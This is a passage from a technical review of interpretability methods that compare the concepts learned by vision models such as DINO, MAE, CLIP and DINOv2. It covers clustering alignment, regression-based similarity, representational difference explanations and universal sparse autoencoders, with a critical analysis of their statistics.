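Evidence from single neurons supports the finding about depth. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four transformers (a supervised model, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE), each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They showed each model 113,305 images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. They then used a separate CLIP model to find the word that best fitted those images from a list of 20,000 common English words. They kept only neurons whose score exceeded the average for their layer, leaving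 about 310 to 330 per layer.

Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. Objects, animals and plants had a small share at first but dominated the late layers. The number of different labels was below 100 in the early layers and roughly doubled by the end. Neurons in the early layers often shared a label, and 19 in the supervised model's first layer were labelled "green". The models differed more in later layers. DINOv2, for instance, had an unusual peak in places and buildings in its middle layers, and MAE had a larger share of neurons for textures and materials than the others.

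This makes it likely that the early layers of all four types of model respond to similar features, but their concepts may not match one to one, because two neurons labelled "green" may respond to different images. The number of different labels also depends on the vocabulary. Dorszewski and colleagues' final vocabulary has only 45 words for colours but 449 for objects and machines, so a layer that mostly responds to colours will have few different labels however finely it distinguishes them.

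### How much agreement to expect by chance

An alignment of, say, 0.8 sounds high, but the Rand index is high even for clusterings that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two models each divide the patches at random into 100 clusters of equal size. Any two patches have a 1% chance of being together in the first model and the same chance in the second. The models therefore agree on

0.01² + 0.99² ≈ 0.98

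of the pairs, nearly always because both keep the patches apart. With 10 clusters the figure is 0.82. Statisticians usually correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and rescaling the rest, which gives the adjusted Rand index.

Noise complicates the comparison because the similarity formula gives 1 for two noise patches, which belong to no cluster, 0.5 for a noise patch and a patch in the middle of a cluster, and 0 for two patches in different clusters. If two models independently assign patches to noise and to 100 equal clusters, and every membership is either 0 or 1, the chance agreement is as follows.

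| Share of patches that are noise | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.63 |
| 80% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.84 |

Actual memberships are graded, so these figures are only a guide, but they fit one detail in the work on language models. The clusters there cover a median of 45% of the data, which puts chance at about 0.63. Specht and colleagues plot the alignments between layers on a colour scale from 0.60 to 0.85, so chance is near the bottom of the scale.

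Vielhaben and colleagues also repeated the concept discovery to see how stable it is. In late layers, two runs on the same model agreed at about 0.84. Two different models are unlikely to agree more closely than that, so 0.84 is a practical ceiling. If about 80% of the patches are noise, chance alignment is only about 0.11 below this ceiling, and an alignment of 0.78 would be roughly halfway between the two.

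Some of the difference between early and late layers could therefore come from the method. If the share of noise changes with depth, the chance level changes too, and concepts that are harder to recover twice from the same model are also harder to match across models. A permutation null would separate these effects from real agreement, but neither the preprint's main text nor its appendix includes one.

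There is better evidence that the score responds to real relationships between representations. Vielhaben and colleagues report that their clusters did better than linear definitions of a concept in a sanity check. Specht and colleagues ran this kind of check on nine language models, assuming that a layer should resemble the layers next to it more than any others. They computed how often each layer's best match was a direct neighbour, and how many standard deviations the alignment with the better-matching neighbour was above that layer's average alignment.

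| Method | Best match is a neighbour | Neighbour's lead, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 99.7% | 2.5 |
| Principal components | 98.3% | 1.9 |
| Linear CKA | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| Non-linear CKA | 100% | 1.7 |

All four methods nearly always find the neighbouring layer, and clusters make it stand out most. But neighbouring layers are also likely to have similar amounts of noise. In these language models, coverage falls from about 0.65 in early layers to about 0.4 in later ones, so a score that partly reflects noise would also do well on this test. A language model released after each stage of its training provides more convincing evidence, because alignment was highest between copies from adjacent stages. Alignment was also strong between Qwen models of different sizes and weak between model families. The overall score can evidently rank representations by how closely related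 they are, at least when the differences are large.

### Why small concepts look close

The distance between individual concepts has a more serious problem. When memberships are all 0 or 1, a pair of patches adds to the distance only if exactly one of the two patches belongs to one concept and not the other. Let s be the share of all patches that belong to exactly one of the two concepts. The formula then reduces to

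distance = 2s(1 − s).

So the distance depends only on the fraction of the dataset's patches on which the concepts differ. Two small concepts can differ on only a few patches, even if they have none in common.

This measure can place two unrelated concepts closer together than two that mostly coincide. Two concepts that each cover 1% of the patches and do not overlap disagree about 2% of the patches, so their distance is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039. Two concepts that each cover 20% of the patches and share four-fifths of them each have 4% to themselves. They disagree about 8% of the patches, so their distance is 2 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.147, almost four times as large.

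Comparing each distance with its permutation null puts the two cases in the right order.

| | No overlap, 1% each | Four-fifths overlap, 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.039 | 0.147 |
| Distance by chance | 0.039 | 0.435 |
| Ratio | 1.01 | 0.34 |

The small concepts are as far apart as chance predicts, and the large ones are much closer than that.

Actual clusters can cover far less than 1% of the sample. Zebras are one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a concept limited to zebras would cover at most about 0.1%. The distance between two concepts of that size can't exceed 0.004, however different they are. A small distance is therefore no evidence that DINO and MAE share a concept for zebra stripes. Showing that they do would require looking at the patches or using a measure of overlap that accounts for cluster size.

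The matching itself is less affected. When all the candidate partners for a concept are the same size, the one with the most overlap still has the smallest distance, but this can fail when the sizes differ. Suppose a concept in model A covers 1% of the patches, and a broader concept in model B covers those patches and others, 3% in total. The distance between them is 0.039. An unrelated concept in model B that covers only 0.5% is at a distance of 0.030, so it would look like the better partner. HDBSCAN can easily produce such size differences, because if the densities differ, it splits one model's stripes into several clusters and leaves another model's stripes whole.

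Neither the preprint nor its appendix corrects the distance for the size of concepts. Specht and colleagues, who cite the later version of the method, also define the distance without this correction. Ranking matched concepts by this distance therefore tends to place small concepts at the universal end, whether or not they correspond. Only pairs with at least one large concept can appear at the unique end, and the concepts in some of those pairs may overlap substantially. The complex textures without a match at layer 6 might be unique to their model or just large. The number of universal or unique concepts is therefore hard to interpret, but a particular match is still credible where both models' patches clearly show the same thing. The preprint's abstract presents separating common from unique features as the aim, whereas the published abstract by Vielhaben and colleagues mentions universal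 concepts but not unique ones.

### Supervision and semantic organisation

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared how each model arranges its own concepts with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy and from which ImageNet takes its categories. According to a summary by Dorszewski and colleagues, the early and middle layers contained fewer concepts than the last layer, and these fitted WordNet poorly. The concepts in the last layer were partly organised by classes such as objects and organisms.

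This order was weakest in the last layers of the supervised model. Although that model was the only one of the four to learn WordNet's categories directly, its loss does not reward it for capturing how those categories are related. DINO and MAE are not trained to separate categories, so visual resemblance between related animals can affect where the models place images of them.

The preprint describes the result as a correlation between supervision and reduced semantic structure. The published abstract makes a cautious causal claim, that supervision "tends to reduce" semantic organisation. Four models are limited evidence for this. If training had no effect and the order of the models were random, the most supervised model would still come last one time in four. Even the three models trained on ImageNet differ in how long they trained and how their developers altered the images during training.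 Training several models of each kind from different random starting points would show how much of the difference is due to the labels.

A supervised model can have many semantic concepts and still arrange them poorly. In the neuron study, the supervised transformer tended to have the largest number of different neuron labels and MAE the smallest, and a very high share of the supervised model's late-layer neurons responded to natural elements and organisms. Dorszewski and colleagues also trained the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP further to recognise either 200 bird species or 8 types of blood cell, and compared each model before and after. This comparison is more controlled because the starting model is the same. The number of different concepts generally fell, and the rest shifted towards categories relevant to the task. Training on a narrow set of labels can therefore remove concepts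 that a model already had, though the study did not measure whether it also changes how the remaining ones are arranged.

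## Predicting one model's concepts from another model's activations

One-to-one matching understates what two models share when they divide the same information into different concepts. Another approach is to measure how well one model's activations predict where a concept from the other model occurs. This approach grew out of earlier work that matched single neurons and image regions.

### Matching neurons and regions

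Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched eight models, including a DINO transformer, an MAE and three image generators, for neurons that respond alike. They produced 1,600 images with a generator and correlated each of its neurons with each neuron of a recognition model across all images and positions. They kept a pair if each neuron was among the other's five best matches, and kept a generator neuron if it had such a partner in every recognition model. After they merged duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained. For photographs of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these included the person's head, the hand, the fish and shading. However, correlation can mislead. In one image, a generator and a DINO network both responded where a dog's tongue would usually be, although the tongue wasn't visible.

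This approach cannot find a concept that a model spreads over many neurons, so it cannot estimate the share of concepts that models have in common. The share of neurons they have in common is easier to measure. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) matched neurons in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio (a masked autoencoder) with neurons in image generators of similar size. The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase in neurons, about the range the paper covered, gives 4 to 7 times as many matches, but the matched fraction falls to 26–44% of its starting value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

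So the number of shared neurons rises while the fraction shared falls, but the same may not be true of concepts. Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling fraction to superposition, in which each network mixes its less important features across neurons in its own way. If two networks had the same features but mixed them differently, neuron matching would miss the overlap.

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, matched groups of activations instead of neurons. They divided each video into regions that extend through time and clustered the regions' activations into concepts. They then took one concept from each of four models and scored the set by dividing the area where all four concepts are present by the area where at least one is. They found 40 four-way matches, which they call Rosetta concepts, with an average score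 of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% over all possible combinations. This gap is less impressive than it looks because they had already discarded combinations that scored below 15%. A fairer baseline would be the best matches found after shuffling the videos. The individual matches are still informative. Every model had concepts that track objects, and all except the one trained on synthetic videos had concepts that track hands, which suggests that training data can determine whether a concept appears.

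### Regression from one model to the other

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RSVC, a method that extracts concepts from each model separately but does not require the two lists to correspond.

The method finds a model's concepts for one category at a time. For blue jays, it takes images that model 1 classifies as blue jays, cuts each into 16 patches and enlarges every patch to full size. Model 1 processes each patch as a separate image, so the activation for a patch of tail contains no information from the rest of the bird. For transformers, the activation is the final state of the CLS token. The method then factorises the activations as A ≈ ZD, where D contains ten concept vectors and Z contains their non-negative strengths in each patch.

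Next they run the same patches through model 2. Let z be the strengths of one of model 1's concepts, and let A₂ hold model 2's activations. They look for weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σ_i ((A₂w)_i − z_i)² + 0.1 × Σ_j |w_j|.

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which limits overfitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths on images that the regression was not trained on. Correlation ignores scale and offset, so a prediction of (1, 1, 2, 3) for true strengths of (0, 0, 2, 4) scores a perfect 1.

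Each regression covers a single category, so being able to distinguish birds from cars does not raise a model's score. For example, it has to distinguish tails from the other things in blue jay photographs. Using new images also puts the chance level near zero, unlike that of the Rand index.

Kondapaneni and colleagues checked that the score can detect a missing concept. They trained two small convolutional networks on bird photographs, some with an added pink square. In the first network's training images, the square appeared only on common eiders, a duck species, and so helped to identify them. In the second network's images, it appeared at random on any species. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was about 0), but they did well at predicting its concepts for the eider's plumage and for water. The researchers planted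 this difference deliberately, and natural differences between models are rarely so sharp.

### Why the same-model baseline is needed

A model's own activations do not predict its concepts perfectly either. The factorisation leaves out part of each activation, and the penalty limits the regression. A third reason is that concept strengths cannot be negative. Suppose a concept's strength is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the activations contain x itself. No straight line fits the strength for both positive and negative x. If x follows a normal distribution centred on zero, its correlation with the strength is only 0.86, even though x determines the strength exactly.

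A cross-model score of 0.6 is ambiguous on its own. If the first model's own activations predict the same concept at 0.95, the second model lacks something the first has. If they predict it at only 0.62, the concept is hard to predict linearly from any activations, and the low score is almost no evidence about the second model. Kondapaneni and colleagues computed this same-model baseline for every concept. Same-model scores were much higher than cross-model scores overall, so the task is feasible, but some vision transformers had important concepts that even their own activations predicted poorly.

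### Results for four pairs of models

The comparison covered four pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% on ImageNet | Size |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% on ImageNet | Architecture |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% on ImageNet | Size |
| DINO and MAE | 71.2% each on NABirds | Pretraining task |

ViT-S is a small supervised transformer, and ViT-L is a large one. Before comparing DINO and MAE, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained both further on NABirds, a collection of labelled bird photographs.

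In all four pairs, concepts tended to score above 0.6. The convolutional networks had a longer tail of low scores than the transformers, mostly for concepts that mattered little to their decisions. In ViT-S and ViT-L, some concepts mattered a good deal despite low or medium scores. One such concept in ViT-L responds to grey whales floating level with the surface. The prediction from ViT-S was too low for these whales and too high for whales breaching or raising their tails, which suggests that ViT-S did not separate calm whales from active ones. Both models learned from labels, so size alone may produce such differences.

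The comparison between DINO and MAE is the relevant one for training paradigms. Their average similarity was 0.80 in both directions, and it stayed at 0.80 when Kondapaneni and colleagues repeated the bird training with a different random seed. Two copies of DINO that differed only in this seed averaged 0.89. So of the 0.20 gap between the DINO–MAE similarity and a perfect score of 1, 0.11 is present even when the pretraining is the same, and changing from DINO to MAE adds the other 0.09. A prediction with a correlation of 0.80 accounts for at most 64% of the variance in a concept's strength, and one with a correlation of 0.89 for at most 79%.

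This fits the clustering comparison, where DINO and MAE were also close. But the agreement here could also come from the bird training, since both models had just learned the same labels from the same photographs and may have gained shared concepts that neither had before. Comparing the models before that training would show whether they already agreed.

One of DINO's concepts isolates the tail of the blue jay. Predictions from MAE's activations were too low for tails and too high for seemingly random patches, so MAE probably has no separate feature for tails at that point in the network. Similarly, ResNet-50's activations could not reproduce a ViT-S concept for mixed fruit that includes strawberries. Displaying the patches with the largest prediction errors is a good way to study such cases, because two concepts can share their ten strongest patches and differ on all the others. However,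 Kondapaneni and colleagues picked these examples themselves, from ten concepts per category.

The researchers also chose how many concepts the factorisation extracts. When they increased this number from 10 to 20, the number of dissimilar concepts rose disproportionately. The fraction of a model's concepts that another model lacks therefore depends on how many concepts are extracted.

They also varied the training of small convolutional networks. Changing the random seed hardly mattered, and leaving out all 169 categories of waterbirds made the concepts only slightly more dissimilar. Adding photographs of cars had a larger effect, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet had the largest. Much of the difference between two models trained under different paradigms could therefore come from their training images.

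### The replacement test

A low correlation could be harmless if the prediction goes wrong only on patches that do not affect the model's decision. To check this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replace one concept at a time:

1. Take model 1's concept strengths Z and overwrite one column with the strengths predicted from model 2.
2. Multiply by D to rebuild the activations, and pass these to model 1's output head.
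3. Do the same with the strengths predicted from model 1's own activations, and compare the two results.

Suppose a patch has a tail strength of 3 and a blue-feather strength of 2, and the head adds these to get a score of 5 for blue jay, against 4 for some other bird. If model 1's own activations predict a tail strength of 2.8, the score becomes 4.8 and the decision is still blue jay. If model 2's activations predict 1.5, the score falls to 3.5 and the decision changes to the other bird. If the head did not use tail strength, neither prediction would change the score.

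Changes in the rebuilt activations, the head's probabilities and the chosen category all tended to grow as the cross-model score fell further below the same-model score. The probabilities changed only when the concept was important to model 1, where importance is the average effect on the category's score of turning the concept up from zero to its actual strength. The pattern roughly held for all four pairs. For DINO and MAE, even small drops in similarity had sizeable effects, though these could come from the bird dataset as well as from pretraining.

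The first of the three results is nearly guaranteed, because the rebuilt activations differ by exactly the gap between the two predictions times the length of the concept vector. The other two are more informative, because they show that low scores for important concepts involve patches on which model 1's decision depends. Model 2 may still reach the same answer using other features, which this test does not check because model 2 never classifies anything in it.

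Neither similar nor dissimilar concepts consistently matter more to decisions. Some important concepts were well shared, but in every pair of models except DINO and MAE, others had low or medium similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that differences in behaviour come mostly from many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance acting together, along with a few important concepts that one model largely lacks. If so, sorting concepts into only shared and unique leaves out the middle group, which contributes most to these differences.

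### Searching for differences directly

RSVC finds a difference only if the factorisation happens to isolate it. The same team's next method, RDX, looks directly for differences between the two models (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025, *Representational Difference Explanations*). In RDX, a concept is a small set of images that one model places close together and the other does not.

For each image, RDX ranks all the other images by distance, once in model A and once in model B. If image j is the r_A-th closest to image i in model A and the r_B-th closest in model B, the difference for the pair is

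G = tanh(γ (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B)),

where γ is 0.05 or 0.1. Dividing by the smaller rank makes the measure local. With γ = 0.1, a pair ranked 1st in A and 101st in B gets a difference of almost −1, while a pair ranked 500th and 600th gets only −0.02.

RDX then turns the differences into a graph. Each node is an image, and the link between two images has strength exp(−5G). Link strengths are as high as 148 for pairs that are close only in model A, about 1 for pairs that are about equally close in both models, and near 0 for pairs that are close only in model B. RDX splits the graph into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups, discards the group with the weakest links, and displays nine images from each of the others. Swapping the models gives the groups of images that are close only in B.

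Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RDX on differences they had created. They trained one network to give upside-down digits the same labels as upright ones, and another to give them new labels. RDX showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down digits and the second separated them, while the groups found by non-negative factorisation looked nearly random. In another test, they used a list of 112 bird attributes as the representation and deleted "spotted wing" from it, and RDX identified spotted wings as the difference.

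They also compared RDX with sparse autoencoders and three other standard methods, measuring the fraction of displayed image pairs that are closer in one model than in the other. RDX scored best throughout, but it selects images by almost the same criterion. They recognise that this measure should not be optimised directly, and found two versions of RDX that scored about equally but displayed quite different things. The sparse autoencoders were also tiny, with only three or five entries to match the number of groups on display, so the comparison is weak evidence about dictionaries with thousands of entries. They discuss RSVC and jointly trained dictionaries but did not run either, objecting that RSVC gives partly overlapping concepts and that jointly trained dictionaries need new training for every set of models.

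In the comparisons between vision transformers, each set of images came from a few easily confused categories. On photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, the groups specific to DINOv2 mostly followed the type of animal, such as tan gibbons and white-cheeked gibbons. Several groups specific to the original DINO followed the setting, such as animals behind fencing, siamangs lying in grass and blurry pictures taken through glass. DINOv2 seems less tied to the background here, but the practical difference was small, since a linear classifier reached 91.8% accuracy with DINO's activations and 92.1% with DINOv2's.

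The other pair was CLIP and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on iNaturalist, a collection of labelled wildlife photographs. For images of four maple species, four of the five groups specific to the fine-tuned model contained nine images of a single species, and the fifth contained seven of one species. The groups specific to the original CLIP were mostly mixed; the two most uniform contained seven and eight red maples, respectively. Fine-tuning on species labels apparently made the model group the images more by species, and linear classification accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.6%. For crows and ravens, classification did not improve, and one group specific to the original CLIP consisted of footprints.

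These findings are hypotheses about particular images. RDX returns a preset number of groups, however small the differences between the models, so it cannot show what fraction of a model's concepts is unique. A group it identifies as specific to DINOv2 may also be present in DINO, with the same images just somewhat farther apart.

### Extracted and readable concepts

A method can fail to extract a concept that is still readable from a model's activations. In an example from Kondapaneni and colleagues, factorising one model's activations yields a single concept for a dog's ears and snout together, while factorising another's yields a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and by the same amount, the combined concept has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with each separate one, so a threshold of 0.8 would label it unique. But a regression on the second model's activations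 can add the two separate concepts to predict the combined one, with a score close to 1.

They measured how often this matters by scoring each concept twice, once against its best match in the other model's list and once by regression. Regression gave the higher score for most concepts in all four pairs. Comparing extracted lists therefore tends to underestimate what models have in common, and a concept without a counterpart in the other list may result from how the factorisation divided the activations.

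How well one model's activations predict another model's concepts depends on which model is used to predict the other. In the example, the second model's activations predict the combined concept perfectly, but if the first model stores only the sum, its activations predict "ears" with a score of at most 0.71. In that case, the second model holds everything the first does and more, but a single score for the pair would not show this.

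RDX gave a similar result when Kondapaneni and colleagues compared CLIP with its fine-tuned version. They ran the comparison with and without first applying a linear map to one model's activations to bring its similarities between images as close as possible to the other's. Without the map, RDX found a group of maples in autumn colours that only the original CLIP placed close together, but this group disappeared when they applied the map. The fine-tuned model evidently still encoded autumn colours but gave them little weight in its distances between images. This result calls for some caution because a map with far more weights than there are images can itself create agreement, although they chose the map by its fit to images held back from training.

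Readability is also a lenient standard. A regression on hundreds of coordinates might predict simple properties, such as brightness or a dominant colour, from the activations of almost any network, so an untrained transformer would be a useful control. A model may also not use a concept that can be read from its activations. RSVC measures a concept's importance only in the model it came from, so a high score for one of DINO's concepts doesn't show whether MAE uses it.

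## One shared dictionary for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised model

Clustering and regression both start from concepts extracted from one model at a time. At ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, Thasarathan and colleagues presented the universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), a single autoencoder trained on three models at once. The models are DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Each entry of the autoencoder's code should stand for the same concept in all three models, such as bolts for entry 2,824, so there is no need to match concepts afterwards.

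The autoencoder learns from final-layer patch activations on ImageNet's training images. SigLIP has no class token, so Thasarathan and colleagues dropped the class tokens of the other two models. They also resampled DINOv2's patch grid to match the 16-pixel patches of the others, so each activation has a counterpart covering the same part of the image. They then put the three sets of activations on a common scale.

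### The training loop

Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder, but all three use the same code of 6,144 entries. One training step works as follows:

1. Pick one model i at random and take a batch of its activations, A_i.
2. Encode them as Z = TopK(W_i(A_i − b_i)).
3. Rebuild the activations of every model j from this one code, as ZD_j.
4. Add up the errors over all three models: L = Σ_j ‖A_j − ZD_j‖.
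5. Adjust encoder i and decoder i to reduce L.

In practice, they summed absolute errors instead of squared ones, because this improved training and gave concepts that were easier to interpret.

Suppose SigLIP's encoder gives a patch of sky a value of 2 on a "blue" entry and 0 on all others. The vector for "blue" is (1, 0) in SigLIP's dictionary, (0, 1) in DINOv2's and (0.6, 0.8) in the supervised model's. The decoders therefore rebuild the patch as (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.2, 1.6). If the actual activations are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1.2, 1.6), only the DINOv2 reconstruction is wrong, and the loss is 1. The three "blue" vectors can point in any direction because each belongs to a different coordinate system. Only the value for how strongly the patch expresses "blue" has to be the same across the models.

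The loop above computes three reconstructions per step as a compromise. Running every encoder with every decoder would take nine and use a lot of memory, while training on one random pair of models at a time converges slowly.

Because of step 5, a decoder learns only when its own model is picked, so it learns only from its own encoder's codes. The encoders therefore have to make the codes compatible. For example, SigLIP's encoder has to produce codes that DINOv2's decoder can use, although that decoder learned only from DINOv2's codes. But the loss never directly compares the codes that two encoders give the same patch. Different models can therefore use different entries for the same input, as Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini point out in *SPARC* (2025).

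### Rebuilding one model from another's code

Thasarathan and colleagues measure reconstruction by R², which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the activations' total squared distance from their mean. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. The scores on ImageNet's validation images follow, with two for each pair of models because either model can supply the code.

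| Reconstruction | R² |
|---|---|
| DINOv2 from its own code | 0.77 |
| SigLIP from its own code | 0.61 |
| Supervised model from its own code | 0.59 |
| Between DINOv2 and the supervised model | 0.31 and 0.45 |
| Between SigLIP and DINOv2 | 0.31 and 0.36 |
| Between SigLIP and the supervised model | 0.25 and 0.30 |

On average, one model's code explains 33% of the variance in a second model's activations, half as much as the second model's own code. Separate dictionaries explain about 80% of the variance for DINOv2 and 70% for SigLIP and the supervised model, so sharing a dictionary lowers the figure slightly for DINOv2 and by about 10 percentage points for the other two.

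The positive scores between models show that the code carries some information from one model to another. Like CKA, they do not measure how many concepts the models share, because a few patterns that vary a lot, such as the contrast between foreground and background, could account for much of a score of 0.3.

The dictionary also works on images unlike those it was trained on. DINOv2's own-code score was 0.69 on texture photographs and 0.75 on celebrity faces. The supervised model's score fell further, to 0.46 and 0.45. An entry for animal jaws also responded to human jaws, and one for checkerboards responded to tiles, sudoku grids and crosswords.

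In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) try to separate common content from model-specific content during training. They use the same three kinds of model, with one shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each model. The shared dictionary alone reaches an R² of 0.54, the private ones alone average 0.11, and together they reach 0.60. The training loss pushes content into the shared dictionary, because it separately penalizes errors that dictionary makes on its own but has no such penalty for the private ones. The shared dictionary's R², which is 90% of the combined figure, may therefore overstate how much the models have in common. Some entries in a large shared dictionary could also end up serving only one model, although another term in the loss discourages this.

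### Firing entropy

To find out which entries the three models have in common, Thasarathan and colleagues count how often each one fires, meaning that its value in the code exceeds a threshold. Let F_i be the number of patches on which a concept fires in model i, and let p_i be that number divided by the total for all three models. The firing entropy is

FE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3.

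Dividing by ln 3 makes the maximum 1, which a concept reaches when it fires equally often in all three models. If it fires equally often in two models and never in the third, the shares are ½, ½ and 0, and the entropy is

FE = ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.693 / 1.099 = 0.63.

A few more cases show what the score can and cannot distinguish.

| Firings in the three models | Firing entropy |
|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 on the same patches | 1 |
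| 100, 100, 100 on entirely different patches | 1 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 0.63 |
| 240, 30, 30 | 0.58 |
| 285, 15, 0 | 0.18 |
| 300, 0, 0 | 0 |

Scores across the whole dictionary peak at 1 and at about 0.6. More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts, about a sixth, are at the upper peak, and few score below 0.2. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is strongly universal, that the concepts around 0.6 favour two of the three models, and that few concepts are specific to one.

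The lower peak is close to 0.63, the score expected for concepts shared by two models. But a concept with 80% of its firings in one model scores 0.58, so some concepts at this peak may belong mostly to one model. There are few unique concepts partly because the definition is strict, since a score below 0.2 requires about 95% of the firings to come from one model. The number of unique concepts also depends on the images. The texture photographs produced a third peak, made up of concepts that fire in only one model.

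The more serious problem is that entropy compares only the number of firings. An entry that fires on 100 patches of grass in DINOv2, 100 dog faces in SigLIP and 100 bolts in the supervised model gets a perfect score. Shuffling each model's activations across patches would leave every concept's entropy unchanged. TopK also helps to balance the counts from the start, because it gives each model the same maximum number of active entries per patch. The 1,000 concepts at peak entropy are therefore only candidates for universal concepts, and a different measure is needed to show whether they correspond across models.

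### Co-firing

A co-fire is a patch on which a concept fires in all three models at once. The co-firing proportion for model i is the number of co-fires divided by the number of times the concept fires in that model:

CFP_i = C / F_i.

Suppose a concept fires on 400 patches in DINOv2 and 300 in each of the other two models, and 100 of these patches are common to all three. Its co-firing proportion is 0.25 for DINOv2 and 0.33 for the others. Its firing entropy is 0.99, even though most of its firings in each model are on patches where it doesn't fire in at least one of the other two.

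The actual averages are 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the supervised model, similar to those in the example. They cover only the 1,000 concepts that contribute most to reconstruction, not the whole dictionary. Even among these concepts, about two-thirds or more of the firings are not co-fires.

This is still far above chance for a rare concept. If a concept fires independently on 1% of patches in each model, only 0.01% of its firings will be co-fires. But chance rises with the square of the firing rate, so it is 25% for a concept that fires on half of all patches. A proportion of 0.3 would be strong evidence of correspondence for "bolts" and almost none for something as common as "background".

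According to the paper's text, the most shared concepts are a group of about 100 that co-fire 50–80% of the time, but according to a figure caption, they are a group of 200 that co-fire 60–80% of the time. These accounts are inconsistent, because the figure sorts concepts by co-firing proportion, and if the top 200 all reached 60%, the top 100 would too. On either account, roughly 100 or more concepts co-fire at least half the time, though even 200 would be only about 3% of the dictionary. The co-firing proportion falls gradually below this top group, so there is no natural cut-off between universal concepts and the rest.

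This gives some support to the version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in which models share a core of concepts and each model adds others. The core looks small by number of entries, but those entries may account for much of the reconstruction.

DINOv2's lower average proportion of co-fires doesn't show that SigLIP and the supervised model share more concepts with each other than with DINOv2, although Thasarathan and colleagues infer this from it. For any one concept, the number of co-fires is the same for all three models, so DINOv2's proportion is lower only if the concept fires on more patches in DINOv2. A co-fire also requires the concept to fire in all three models, so co-fires cannot show which two are closest. The reconstruction scores suggest the opposite, since SigLIP and the supervised model were the worst of the three pairs at reconstructing each other.

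### Co-firing and importance

The claim that the most universal concepts are also the most important depends on measuring importance by energy. A concept's energy is the squared length of its dictionary vector after scaling by the concept's average activation, so it measures how much the concept contributes to the average reconstruction. The 100 concepts with the highest energy include "yellow", "blue", thin wiry objects, bolts, dog faces without the eyes, open animal jaws and the faces of animals in a group. These examples appear in models with very different training.

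Energy correlated with the number of co-fires at 0.63 over all concepts and at 0.89 over concepts with at least 1,000 co-fires. Much of this correlation may come from how the two quantities are defined, since a concept that fires often has more opportunities to co-fire and a higher average activation.

Consider two concepts that are equally strong whenever they fire and have dictionary vectors of equal length.

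| | Broad concept | Narrow concept |
|---|---|---|
| Firings in each model | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Co-fires | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Co-firing proportion | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Relative energy | 25 | 1 |

The broad concept has more co-fires than the narrow one. It also has 25 times the energy, because its average activation is five times as high and energy is the square of average activation. Yet the narrow concept corresponds much better between models. A fairer test would take concepts that fire about equally often and correlate their energy with their co-firing proportion.

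Energy also does not measure whether a model uses a concept to make decisions. Kondapaneni and colleagues measured that directly and found that similar concepts did not consistently matter more than dissimilar ones. Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 162 models also gives a conflicting result on importance.

### Comparison with separately trained dictionaries

If the shared dictionary describes concepts that each model really has, many of them should also appear in a dictionary trained on that model alone. To test this, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model, paired its vectors one to one with the shared dictionary's vectors for that model, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. As a baseline, they used random vectors with the same mean and variance as the model's own dictionary.

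| | Matched concepts | Average similarity, all concepts | Average similarity, 1,000 concepts with the most co-firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Supervised model | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random vectors | 0% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so this is a lenient standard, yet most of the shared dictionary fails it. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. The mismatch could also arise because sparse autoencoders are unstable, in which case two trained separately on DINOv2 would also differ in many of their concepts. Comparing two such dictionaries would show how much of the mismatch comes from joint training. In any case, joint training favours concepts that several models share.

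The last column shows that the concepts that co-fire most are easier to find in the separate dictionaries, especially DINOv2's, where the average similarity rises from 0.36 to 0.65. Joint training is therefore unlikely to have created most of these concepts by itself.

### Whether an entry has the same meaning in every model

*Coordinated activation maximisation* is a way to look for differences within a shared concept. For entry k and model i, it searches for the image x that maximises

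Z_k(x) − λR(x),

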